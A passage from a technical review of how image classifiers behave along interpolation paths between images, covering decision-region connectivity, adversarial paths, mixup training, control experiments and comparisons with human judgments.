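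They offer only a proof sketch. It treats the labels of neighbouring cubes as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs. They expect this similarity to make paths more likely, but it does not guarantee a path. If a space consists of thick layers coloured red, blue and red, almost every cube matches its neighbours, yet no red path joins the two red layers. A proof would have to rule out arrangements like this.

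The experimental support is also limited. In an untrained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-sized inputs, Vrabel and colleagues generated two synthetic images with very low loss for the same class. After two rounds of detours, they connected the images by a path of four straight segments with a loss below 0.001. The same procedure failed on an untrained GoogLeNet because it couldn't generate suitable starting images. The conjecture doesn't cover trained networks, where the low-loss paths are nearly straight. The researchers suggest that training favours functions that change little between similar images, but they call this explanation speculative.

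### Filling loops to look for holes

A connected region can still have a hole, as the letter O does, even in a space with many dimensions. In three dimensions, the space around an infinitely long pole is connected, but a loop around the pole can't shrink to a point without crossing it. In any higher dimension, removing a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the whole space leaves the same kind of hole.

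In May 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün tested for such holes by trying to fill loops with surfaces. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using the bent paths of Fawzi and colleagues. Their first surface consisted of plain blends of the four images. If any sampled blend in a patch of the surface had a different label, they split that patch into four and repaired any new corner that had the wrong label by moving it slightly. They repeated this on every failing patch while keeping the loop fixed.

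A patch passed if every point on a grid within it had the right label, or if its four corners had the right label and were no more than half a grey level apart. A surface that still had failing patches after 14 rounds of division counted as unresolved.

They built one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in each of six networks, and filled all 6,000.

| Network | Loops filled | Filled by plain blends alone | Mean number of patches |
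|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The third column also shows that many decision regions are not convex. Whenever the plain blends failed, some blend of four images from a region lay outside it, which cannot happen in a convex region. This happened for 935 of the 1,000 labels in DenseNet-121 and 585 in Swin-T. The remaining regions may not be convex either, since one set of four images is a weak test.

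Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. An untrained network tends to give almost every image the same label, so they first subtracted each class's average logit to get a variety of labels. On average, 82% of the plain blends kept the label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the adjusted untrained ones. A better search might have filled the other 643 loops, so they do not prove that there are holes. The adjustment also changes the regions, so training may not account for the whole difference.

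The method can miss small holes. Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on a loop around a known hole in an artificial region. It correctly left the loop unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but wrongly reported the loop as filled when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. They stress that this limit may differ in a real network.

Half a grey level is also coarse compared with the distances at which these networks change their labels. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, no repair moved a corner by more than a twentieth of a grey level. A patch accepted for its size could therefore contain a spot with another label. When they classified 8,450 points on two of the Swin-T surfaces, six had the wrong label, and all six were inside patches accepted for their size.

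The perfect success rate also depends on the chosen threshold. At other thresholds, from a quarter to twice the usual value, the repair step failed on 13 of 588 attempts. A region is simply connected only if every loop in it can shrink to a point, but this study tested one loop per label in each ImageNet network. The results make large holes between ordinary images of a class unlikely, but they don't exclude small holes or holes far from any photograph.

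### Paths on which confidence never falls

A path that stays in one region can still lead to a picture of something else. The altered images of Balasubramanian and colleagues, such as the terrier that a ResNet-50 classifies as a goose, are an extreme case. Along straight paths to such images, confidence in the starting image's class averaged 0.96 in the ResNet-50 and 0.94 in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, so the effect isn't specific to convolutional networks.

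For the ResNet-50, the altered images differed from ordinary photographs of the target class by a root mean square of only 0.008, or about two grey levels. A path from the goose to the unaltered terrier must cross a boundary if the network classifies both correctly, but changing the terrier by two grey levels removes the crossing. The two paths are even closer before they reach the terrier, because the difference between them grows in proportion to α. A tester who had only one of these curves would be badly misled about what the network does nearby.

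High confidence along a path therefore doesn't show that the two pictures have anything in common to a human viewer, or that the end image is genuine. Vrabel and colleagues found high barriers between real and adversarial images, but these altered images have no such barrier, so they would probably get past a detector that relies on barriers.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found paths like this from each source image towards images of many other classes. They describe the result as a star-like structure, with the source image at the centre and a long arm towards each target. Confidence in the source class was lower between the arms. Across the triangle of blends between the source and two altered images, it averaged 0.56 for the ResNet-50 and 0.68 for DeiT-S.

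The average over the triangle probably understates the drop in confidence. Each triangle had 66 sample points, as would a regular grid with 11 points on each side. In such a grid, 21 points lie on the two sides that start at the source image, where confidence is known to be high. If those points average 0.96 for the ResNet-50, the other 45 average only about 0.37, so the high-confidence set is far from convex even though it contains long straight paths.

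Training a network to resist adversarial attacks did not remove the effect. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a mean confidence of 0.93 along the paths and 0.83 over the triangles, although its confidence in the source images was only 0.88. It was therefore less sensitive than the ordinary network to these large changes in content. Its altered images differed from the target photographs by about seven grey levels, somewhat more than the ordinary network's did, but still looked very similar to them.

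### One line, many lines and a flat slice

The table lists what each kind of observation can establish, assuming that the samples have not missed a change of label.

| Observation | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A path between two images of one class leaves the class | The region is not convex | The region has separate pieces |
| A path between two images stays in the class | Both images lie in one connected piece | The region is convex, or the images look alike |
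| Chains of such paths join every image in a set | All of these images lie in one connected piece | The region has no other pieces and no holes |
| A flat slice shows two separate patches of one class | The region is not convex | The region has separate pieces |
| A surface inside the region fills a loop | That loop can shrink to a point | Every other loop can too |

A flat slice contains all the blends of three images, so it can show that regions that look separate along a line are connected. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a line passes through five regions but the surrounding slice has only three, because some of the stretches on the line join up beside it. Regions that look separate in a slice may in turn be connected through any of the thousands of other dimensions, just as a cut through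 a doughnut can show two separate discs.

Sampling many lines can still show how finely a network divides the space between images. Li and colleagues counted the separate stretches of a single label on lines between random CIFAR-10 training images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Networks with fewer stretches had a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 within each kind of network and 0.93 across all three. These correlations are strong, but the training settings affect both quantities, so they don't show that reducing the number of stretches would by itself improve a network. The count also describes only the lines, so a network with many stretches per line could still have one connected region for each class.

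Proving that a decision region has separate pieces would require ruling out every possible path between them, including bent ones. Failing to find a straight or bent path doesn't prove this, no matter how many are tested. Finding a path that stays within the region does show that the two images at its ends are connected, up to the resolution of the samples.

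## Intermediate images unlike the training data

Almost all the images between the two ends of a straight path are unlike any photograph in the training set. If the predicted label changes among these images, the cause may be the features that separate the two classes or just how unusual the images are, and the probability curve can look the same in either case.

### What blending does to a picture

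If the brightness rises by 100 levels at the edge of a cat's ear, it rises by only 100(1 − α) in the blend, where the dog's edges also appear with their contrast scaled by α. Halfway along, the picture has roughly twice as many edges as either photograph, each at half its original contrast. Many of these edges cross where neither photograph has a corner.

Overall contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values, falls too. If both images have variance v and their pixel values have correlation ρ, the usual formula for a weighted sum gives the blend a variance of

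[(1 − α)² + α² + 2ρα(1 − α)] × v.

For uncorrelated images the last term is zero, so the variance is multiplied by (1 − α)² + α². This factor is 1 at both ends and falls to 0.5 at the midpoint, where the standard deviation is √0.5 times the original, or about 71% of it.

Photographs often share some structure, such as a bright sky at the top, which makes ρ positive and the loss smaller. For two images with the same mean and the same variance v, the root-mean-square difference r satisfies r² = 2v(1 − ρ). With r = 0.3, as in the earlier examples, and a standard deviation of 0.25, ρ is 0.28.

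| α | Strength of source edges | Strength of target edges | Overall contrast, ρ = 0 | Overall contrast, ρ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 91% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 79% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 80% |

The variance at the midpoint is v − r²/4, so pairs that are farther apart lose more contrast. If within-class pairs are closer together than between-class pairs, they also lose less contrast, which is another reason to match path lengths.

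When the two photographs differ in contrast, α misstates how visible each one is. The target's share of the combined contrast is

ασ_t / ((1 − α)σ_s + ασ_t),

where σ_s and σ_t are the two standard deviations. If the source has twice the contrast of the target, the two are equally strong at α = 0.667, not at 0.5. A late crossing on such a path may need no further explanation.

### The objection

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) give the objection a precise basis in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They assume that each image in the set of valid images, M, has exactly one correct label, and that labels are undefined outside M. A classifier is perfect if it labels every image in M correctly, whatever it does outside M.

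Two classifiers that label every real image correctly can still disagree on every blend. Ordinary training minimises an average loss over real images, so adding to the network's output any function that is zero on those images leaves the loss unchanged. Test accuracy is also measured only on real images, so it does not show how a classifier treats blends. If a classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at α = 0.6, the switch may reflect how the network happens to extrapolate to faint, overlapping edges rather than what it uses to tell cats from dogs.

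A network's architecture and training restrict how it can extrapolate, and some evidence suggests that the results are fairly orderly. In *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*, Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada fed half-and-half blends to an 11-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, and plotted the values in its tenth layer. Blends of cars and deer lay between the cars and the deer, and blends of dogs and birds lay between the dogs and the birds. This suggests that the network still detects features of both objects in a blend. But the plots show only these two class pairs, in a two-dimensional projection that could hide large movements in other directions.

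### The reply

The recorded outputs are still facts about the classifier, and someone who deploys it can't always restrict what it receives. An attacker can submit any pixel values, and blended images also occur in ordinary use. A shop window reflects the street over the goods inside, a video editor fades one scene into the next, and a website prints a translucent logo over a photograph. If a classifier confidently labels such a picture "frog", the user gets a wrong answer even if the training set contained nothing similar.

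The objection limits how the results can be explained, but the measurement is still valid. A researcher can report that a network labels a particular blend of a cat and a dog as a frog without assuming anything about manifolds. Claiming that the network has learned that frogs lie between cats and dogs does require such an assumption, and one curve isn't enough evidence for that claim.

The importance of the objection also depends on the purpose of the test. Blends are a reasonable sample of future inputs for a classifier that will run on video with cross-fades, but a poor sample for one that sorts product photographs taken on a white background. In the second case, errors on blends are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in use.

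### Recent evidence from outside the data

High confidence on a blend is weak evidence that the blend resembles the predicted class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels, step by step, until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

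(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

For a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. The figure was similar for CLIP, even when the "class" was a string of random letters.

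These ratios are probably high largely because of the sampling method. The starting noise already varies equally in every direction, so a small adjustment would leave the ratio high for any network. The experiment does show that a few steps of optimisation can lead from noise images all over pixel space to confident predictions of a chosen class. But blends aren't optimised towards a class, so the results don't tell us how often blends get confident predictions.

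Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plotted decision regions on flat slices of image space, each passing through three CIFAR-10 images. Slices through real images showed several regions with detailed shapes. When the researchers first shuffled each image's pixels, which left no recognisable content, the regions became smooth and almost featureless.

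They also prove a lemma about pictures made of uniform random pixels. Suppose an output between 0 and 1 changes by at most L times the root-mean-square difference between two images. For a random picture with n pixel values, the output is then within t of its median with a probability of at least

1 − L exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With n = 3,072 and L = 10, at least 92% of random pictures get an output within 0.1 of the median. With L = 50 the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Networks whose label changes when a picture is altered almost invisibly can easily be that steep, so the plots are better evidence than the lemma. Both the plots and the lemma suggest that noise is a poor substitute for blends, which keep much of the structure of real images.

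The boundaries that a path crosses also differ from those nearest to a photograph. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the average of the principal curvatures, which describe how a surface bends in each direction, at points on the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 ResNets. This average was smaller for boundaries between two test images than for boundaries between a test image and an adversarial version of it. Adversarial training, which trains a network on such altered images, flattened both kinds of boundary. The training method had a much larger effect than architecture or accuracy. A path between two photographs may therefore cross a fairly flat part of the boundary even if the boundary curves much more strongly close to the photographs.

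### Sensitivity near and away from training images

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, directly compared a network's behaviour near its training images with its behaviour between them. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST 128 times, with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units, and averaged the results. They followed three kinds of closed curve through pixel space:

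- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes;
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class;
- a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a digit.

They used two measures of sensitivity. The first is the norm of the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel value:

‖J‖ = √( Σ_k Σ_i (∂p_k/∂x_i)² ).

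If small random noise with variance ε is added to every pixel value, the squared change in the probabilities averages ε‖J‖². The second measure counts how often a ReLU unit switches on or off, which takes the network from one linear region to another. Novak and colleagues counted these switches using about a million points on each curve.

Both measures dropped sharply near the training digits and rose between them. They rose more between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. They stayed about the same along the random ellipses.

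The low Jacobian norm near training digits is partly an effect of the softmax. In Novak and colleagues' approximation, the derivatives contain the same factor p(1 − p) that flattens the ends of a probability curve. A network that has fitted its training digits almost perfectly would therefore have a low norm there even if its logits were as steep as anywhere else. The count of switches does not depend on the softmax, so it is better evidence that the function itself is simpler near the data. A second experiment links this to training, since the boundaries between linear regions on a flat slice through three digits were sparser around the digits after training but not before.

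These curves are not straight paths. At angle θ on an ellipse through three digits, digit k has the weight

1/3 + (2/3)cos(θ − θ_k),

where θ_k is the angle at which the curve reaches that digit. Midway between two digits, each has a weight of 2/3 and the third has a weight of −1/3, so the picture contains a faint negative of a digit that a straight path would leave out. If the three digits are equally far apart, the curve strays from the straight line between two of them by up to 29% of its length.

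Contrast stays constant around the ellipse when the three digits have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation. Loss of contrast therefore can't be the main reason sensitivity rises between the digits, though it could be on a straight path.

Novak and colleagues suggest that blends of the same digit stay closer to realistic images, and warn that this may not hold for more complex datasets. Superimposing two cats, for example, rarely produces something that looks like a cat, while two superimposed 1s can look like a thick 1. The networks they tested were also fully connected. The result supports the objection in that it shows a network can behave quite differently between its training images than on them, but it doesn't show that the behaviour in between is meaningless.

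### Networks trained on blends

The objection mostly lapses for a network that has trained on blended images, but the training target then largely determines the curve. For two training images of classes s and t, mixup's loss on a blend is

−(1 − α) ln p_s(x(α)) − α ln p_t(x(α)),

and training minimises the average over random pairs and random values of α. If a blend has no other label to satisfy, its loss is lowest at p_s = 1 − α and p_t = α, the gradual target described earlier. At the midpoint this minimum is ln 2, or 0.69. A network that gives the source 0.99 and the target 0.01 at that point has a loss of 2.31, so mixup penalises exactly the kind of confident, abrupt curve that ordinary networks often produce.

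How closely a path resembles the training data depends on how mixup draws α. It draws α from a Beta(a, a) distribution, where a is the strength that also affects the smoothness of the output. With a = 1, which Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, all mixing proportions are equally likely. With a = 0.2, one of their settings for ImageNet, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image, so blends like those in the middle of a straight path are much rarer in training. Both settings cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and 200 passes through the data produce 10 million blends, which cover at most 0.8% of the pairs with one mix each.

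Zhang and colleagues report that the network's gradients between training images were smaller when it was trained with mixup. They argue that linear behaviour between images reduces unwanted oscillation. The smaller gradients between images gave only limited protection against attacks in other directions. On ImageNet, the error rate under a one-step adversarial attack was 75.2% with mixup and 90.7% without it. Under a ten-step attack, the rates were 99.6% and 99.9%.

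A classifier can be trained on blended images without blending their labels. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues labelled each blend entirely with the class of the image that made up more of it, so the target switches from one class to the other at α = 0.5. The test error was 5.2%, compared with 5.5% for ordinary training and 4.2% for mixup. Someone comparing probability curves therefore has to know how the labels were assigned as well as how the images were blended.

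Between-class learning goes further by training only on blended images. Tokozume and colleagues always blend images from two different classes, choose the mixing ratio uniformly at random, and train the network to output that ratio. This lowered the error of ResNeXt-101, a large ImageNet network, from 20.4% to 19.4%. For a network trained this way, the ends of the path are less typical of the training data than the middle. Paths between two images of the same class are outside its training data altogether, so a within-class control does not have its usual meaning.

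Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained only on equal averages of two images could still reach a very low error on the original CIFAR-10 training images, but on ImageNet the training error rose substantially. At least for small images in ten classes, the averages carry enough information about the original objects for a network to learn from.

### Blends that look like a third class

A blend can contain a recognisable picture of something else. Guo and colleagues show superimposed images of a handwritten 1 and a 5 that look like an 8. Mixup labels such a blend half "1" and half "5", although the training set contains very similar pictures labelled "8". Guo and colleagues call this conflict manifold intrusion, and prove that no function can satisfy both labels when a blend coincides with a real image.

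Three points on a line are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the correct output is 1 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The function x² fits all three exactly. Mixup, however, gives every blend of the two outer points a target of 1, even at x = 0, where the correct output is 0. On those blends x² averages 1/3, so the targets exceed it by an average of 2/3. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) uses this case to prove that the best solution for ordinary training is not the best for mixup. In a similar example with three points and two classes, *GenLabel* (2022) shows that the conflicting pair moves the best decision boundary away from halfway between the classes, towards the middle point. However, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) finds that mixup also minimises the ordinary loss under fairly mild conditions on the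 data.

The labels of blended images can conflict with each other as well as with those of real images. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a case in which blending one pair labels a point half red and half blue, while blending another pair labels almost the same point 95% blue. The method blends the values in a randomly chosen layer of the network, which can then rearrange its hidden values to reduce such conflicts. A network trained this way receives blended pixels only when the chosen layer is the input. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead weights each blend according to the distance between its two images. A tester who knows only that a model "used mixup" therefore can't tell how much it was trained on images like those along the straight path.

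Manifold intrusion also affects how to interpret an intervening class. If a blend of a 1 and a 5 looks like an 8, "8" is a reasonable answer, but it counts as a miss under Zhang and colleagues' measure. Mixup could reduce misses partly by training the network not to recognise a visible 8. Tokozume and colleagues treat a third class between two others as undesirable because a mixture of two sounds is unlikely to sound like a third. That is plausible for a dog's bark mixed with a car horn, but less so for handwritten digits, which share strokes. The tester should therefore look at the blends before treating an intervening class as an error.

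### Control experiments

The within-class paths described earlier show how much of a change comes from blending in general, but not whether lost contrast or overlapping edges caused it. Contrast needs its own control, and there are two simple ones. The tester can fade the source photograph towards a uniform grey instead of towards the target, which lowers its contrast without adding any edges. If the network still says "cat" with confidence at half contrast, fading alone did not cause a change of label at the midpoint. The tester can also restore the contrast of each blend:

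x_c(α) = μ(α) + (x(α) − μ(α)) / √((1 − α)² + α²),

where μ(α) is the blend's mean pixel value. Tokozume and colleagues describe the same divisor for sounds, whose energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude. For correlated images this formula raises the contrast too far, and it is better to measure the standard deviation of each blend and scale it to the level of the end images. Some pixel values may then fall outside the displayable range, and clipping them would change the picture again.

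If an intervening class disappears once the contrast is restored, low contrast probably helped produce it. If the class remains, the overlap of the two pictures is a more likely cause. Restoring the contrast only partly restores the original edges. At the midpoint between two uncorrelated photographs, it raises each photograph's edges from 50% to 71% of their original strength.

When interpolating from a cat image to a dog image, replacing the dog with an unrelated image separates the effect of adding the dog from the effect of covering up the cat. CIFAR-10 has no class for chairs or flowers, so a photograph of either works if its contrast matches the dog image's. Shuffling the dog image's pixels is easier and keeps their mean and standard deviation exactly, but it creates fine-grained noise that may disturb the network more than any photograph would.

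Suppose the cat logit is 10 on the original photograph, 9 at half contrast, 5 in an even blend with a chair, and 4 in an even blend with a dog. Of the fall of 6 in the dog blend, 1 comes from fading, 4 from adding any second picture, and 1 from the difference between a dog and a chair. This division is approximate because the effects may interact, and it should be averaged over many unrelated images in place of the chair. The dog logit should be checked the same way, because if it rises as much in the blend with the chair, the network is probably not responding to the dog.

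An out-of-distribution score, which estimates how far an input is from the training data, shows where along the path the pictures become unusual. The score can be the negative free energy, which Akhavan Attar and colleagues used, or the distance from the blend's hidden values to those of the nearest training images. The tester calculates the score for several thousand ordinary test photographs, finds the range that contains 95% of these scores, and then plots the blends' scores against α. If the score is still within this range at α = 0.15 but far outside it at 0.5, a crossing at 0.15 is less open to the objection than one at 0.5.

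The score's reliability depends on the network that produces it. A network can score an unusual image as ordinary, so the maximum softmax probability is a poor choice here, given the findings of Salvatore and colleagues. This probability is also misleading for a network trained with mixup, because it falls towards the middle of the path even though training included many such blends. Taking the score from a second network, trained separately and without mixup, avoids some of these problems.

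### Repeating the test on retrained networks

If training does not determine how a network behaves on blends, retraining it from different random starting weights should change that behaviour. Somepalli and colleagues tested this by training each architecture several times on CIFAR-10 and comparing the predicted labels at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes in image space that pass through training images. Two ResNet-18s gave the same label at 80% to 87% of the points, depending on the optimiser. Small vision transformers agreed at 70% to 75% of the points, and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention, agreed at 67% to 68%. Wider convolutional networks tended to agree more.

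With one common optimiser, the ResNet-18 networks had a test accuracy of 95.3% and agreed at 83.7% of the points on the slices. Two networks that are each wrong on 4.7% of test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them. So the networks disagree more often between images than on the test images themselves, as the objection predicts, but they agree far more often than they would if they extrapolated at random.

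It helps to repeat this check on an untrained network. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a measurement on pairs of MNIST digits of the same class, repeated with five random seeds. The result ranged from 88.8% to 89.0% in trained fully connected networks and from 13% to almost 100% in untrained ones. Because training removed most of the variation between seeds, the trained result must come largely from the data and the training procedure. If trained and untrained networks give similar curves, the tester is probably measuring a property of the architecture or of the images.

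For a single image path, the tester can retrain the network five or ten times and report the spread of crossing points and the number of networks that predict each intervening class. If only one network in ten predicts "frog", that prediction is an accident of that network's training and isn't evidence of anything general about cats and dogs, though it may still matter to someone who has deployed that network.

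Agreement between seeds doesn't show that an extra class comes from the images either, because networks with the same architecture can extrapolate in the same way. On one slice through three CIFAR-10 training images, Somepalli and colleagues found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers consistently had an "automobile" region across seeds, while the convolutional networks did not. A tester who had retrained only the transformer would have found the extra class every time and might have attributed it to the images.

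## Comparing with human judgments and more realistic paths

Judging a classifier's output on a blended image requires a standard for what the output should be. Mixup uses the mixing ratio, so a picture that is 75% cat and 25% dog should get a cat probability of 0.75. This treats the softmax probability as the proportion of cat in the blend. In ordinary training, it works more like the chance that a person would label the picture "cat", which is close to 1 if nearly everyone sees a cat in this blend. Halfway along the path, an output of 0.5 for each animal could fit either standard, but it could mean that both animals are present or that only one is and the classifier can't distinguish which one.

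### How people judge pixel blends

In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested how well the mixing ratio matches what people see. They blended CIFAR-10 test images in pixel space, as on the straight path, and had 159 people recruited online judge the results.

Seventy of these people learned which two classes a set of blends combined, then picked the blend they thought others would most likely see as half and half. They chose from 11 blends, spaced 0.1 apart. Across 249 image pairs, the average choice was close to the true midpoint, but many individual choices were not. The chosen blend was at least 0.15 from the midpoint in at least one version of the task for 101 pairs, and in every version for only nine. Some of the variation is noise, since Collins and colleagues found that a person's choice moved by a median of 0.1 when they saw the same blends again.

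Another 81 people judged 2,070 single blends, with mixes of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. They also knew the two classes in each blend, and used sliders to estimate what mix other people would see and how confident those people would be. The median judgment followed an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line assumed in mixup. Judgments of individual blends could be far from both. People judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one 50/50 blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Average confidence fell from 0.79 for the 10% and 90% mixes to 0.63 for the 50/50 mixes.

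These judgments are not fully comparable with a classifier's output, because someone who knows that a picture combines a bird and a cat can estimate the proportions but cannot answer "frog". The remaining eight participants did not know which classes had been combined. They named the most probable class in each of 100 blends, gave it a percentage, and could add a second class and rule others out. On average, 38.3% of the resulting label went to classes that were in neither photograph.

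The 38.3% figure would make many of the "misses" that Zhang and colleagues counted look less like mistakes, but it is weak evidence. Only two people saw each blend, and the labelling method automatically gives some weight to classes that a person has not ruled out. The photographs are also tiny and can be hard to recognise even unblended. Labelling the unblended photographs in the same way would show how much of the 38.3% comes from the blending.

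A tester who wants to compare a classifier with people should leave the classes unnamed, allow "both" and "neither" as answers, and ask more people. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the share saying "cat" is 35 percentage points with two people, 11 with 20 and 7 with 50.

### Training on the human judgments

Collins and colleagues also used the judgments as training labels. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images plus the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. They compared the networks' outputs on 3,000 unblended photographs with labels from about 51 people per photograph. Lower values are better in every column of the table.

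| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy with human labels | Score under a one-step attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 | 13.12 | 0.28 |
| True mixing ratio | 1.65 | 10.62 | 0.23 |
| Ratio judged by people | 1.78 | 11.69 | 0.24 |
| Ratio judged by people, softened by their confidence | 1.48 | 8.89 | 0.19 |

Replacing the true ratio with the human one made the results slightly worse. They improved only when the labels also reflected confidence, by spreading some of the label over all ten classes. The amount of smoothing was 50 × 0.0001^ω, where ω is the reported confidence. If the method adds this amount to every class and rescales the total to 1, the eight classes not in the blend together get about 48% of the label at a confidence of 0.63, and 21% at 0.79.

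The experiment did not apply the same softening to the true mixing ratios, so much of the gain could come from softer labels on strange pictures rather than from the human estimates of the mix.

A larger test fitted an S-shaped curve to the judgments for each pair of classes and used it to label new blends throughout training. This gave a cross-entropy of 1.16 and an attack score of 7.32, compared with 1.15 and 7.46 for ordinary mixup. The difference in attack scores is much smaller than the uncertainty of more than 2 on each, although Collins and colleagues describe it as an increase in robustness. So far, there is better reason to use human judgments to interpret a probability curve than to train a network to reproduce them.

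### People and networks on generated images

Pixel blends look strange to people and differ from the images classifiers are usually trained on, so some researchers instead use generated images that change gradually from one class to another. In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) showed volunteers and several neural networks generated transitions between MNIST digits. The images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network.

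Models with the same accuracy on the standard MNIST test set behaved differently on these images. Vlaar found that more accurate models misclassified fewer of them and that their predictions varied less between training runs on images that people found difficult. That consistency is not obviously desirable. If half of the volunteers read a shape as a 4 and half as a 9, a network that confidently predicts "4" after every training run doesn't reflect the ambiguity.

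A network's boundary may also lie where people see no ambiguity. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used digit-like images generated to lie near the boundaries of neural networks. People largely agreed on the labels for most of these images, with the entropy of their answers near zero. They disagreed on others, where the entropy ranged from 0.5 to 2.

People can also mark a crossing point directly. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, people looked at images generated along a line and marked where the class changed, to provide training data. They could do this effectively. A tester could use the same procedure to compare the human crossing point with the classifier's on the same images.

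### Categorical perception

Psychologists have long studied how people respond to a series of stimuli that changes evenly from one category to another. In a 1957 experiment, listeners heard synthetic speech sounds that went from "ba" to "da" in equal steps. The syllable they reported changed within a narrow range of the series. They were also better at telling two neighbouring sounds apart when the sounds fell on opposite sides of that change than when both sounded like "ba". Psychologists call this combination categorical perception.

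The transition width measures only the abruptness of the label change. To find out whether a network also separates neighbouring images more strongly near the boundary, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, compared the values in each hidden layer for successive images. If f(x) is the list of values in a layer, their measure is the cosine distance

D = 1 − f(x_1)·f(x_2) / (‖f(x_1)‖ ‖f(x_2)‖).

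For a small angle θ between the two lists, D is approximately θ²/2, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples D. This makes peaks look more pronounced than in a plot of the angle. D is also unaffected by changes that multiply every value in the layer by the same number.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal rejected pixel blending because it only superimposes the two pictures. For MNIST, they instead trained an autoencoder, moved in a straight line between two digits in its latent space, and decoded each point into an image. In one example, a 4 gradually became a 9 over 16 images. Before training, the activations in a fully connected network's two hidden layers changed by similar amounts at every step. After training, they changed most where the label switched, and this peak was stronger in the deeper layer.

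They then averaged over many such paths in a network with three hidden layers, aligning the curves at the crossing point. Every layer had a peak, and the peaks were larger in deeper layers. However, they kept only 1,650 of the original 4,500 pairs of digits. In these pairs, the two end classes shared at least 95% of the probability at every step, and the crossing was not too close to either end. This selection suits a study of a single boundary, but the results cannot show how often a third class appears on realistic paths.

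For photographs, a GAN trained on a different collection from the classifier's generated two circular series, each going from one dog to a cat, a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. The changes within each species served as a control. The classifier was a convolutional network with about 95% accuracy on cats and dogs. Its last hidden layer changed mainly between species, while its early layers responded to visible changes of any kind, with the largest peak where a tongue appeared. The two series illustrate the effect but are too few to estimate how strong it usually is.

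Equal steps in latent space can change the picture by unequal amounts, as the tongue example shows, so a peak in a hidden layer is informative only if the pixel change at that step does not account for it. This problem does not arise on a straight pixel path, where every step changes the picture by the same Euclidean distance. A tester can calculate D on such a path without additional models, but the intermediate images will look like double exposures.

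### Fisher information near the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, give a theoretical reason for the peak. They use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to a small change in some quantity. Let x be the position along a path and p_y(x) the true probability of class y for images at that position. The categorical Fisher information is

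F_cat(x) = Σ_y (dp_y/dx)² / p_y.

F_cat is large where a small movement changes the class probabilities a lot. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the log-odds. If the true log-odds fell as 8 − 12α, F_cat would be 36 at the crossing point and 0.05 at the source image.

The neural Fisher information, F_code(x), measures how much the noisy activity of a hidden layer changes in response to the same small movement. For a wide layer with little noise, the information about the class that the noise destroys is approximately

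½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx,

where P(x) is the density of real images at x. To keep this loss small, a network should make its hidden layer most sensitive where F_cat is largest, which is usually near a boundary. Abrupt changes there are therefore an expected result of successful learning and do not by themselves indicate a fault.

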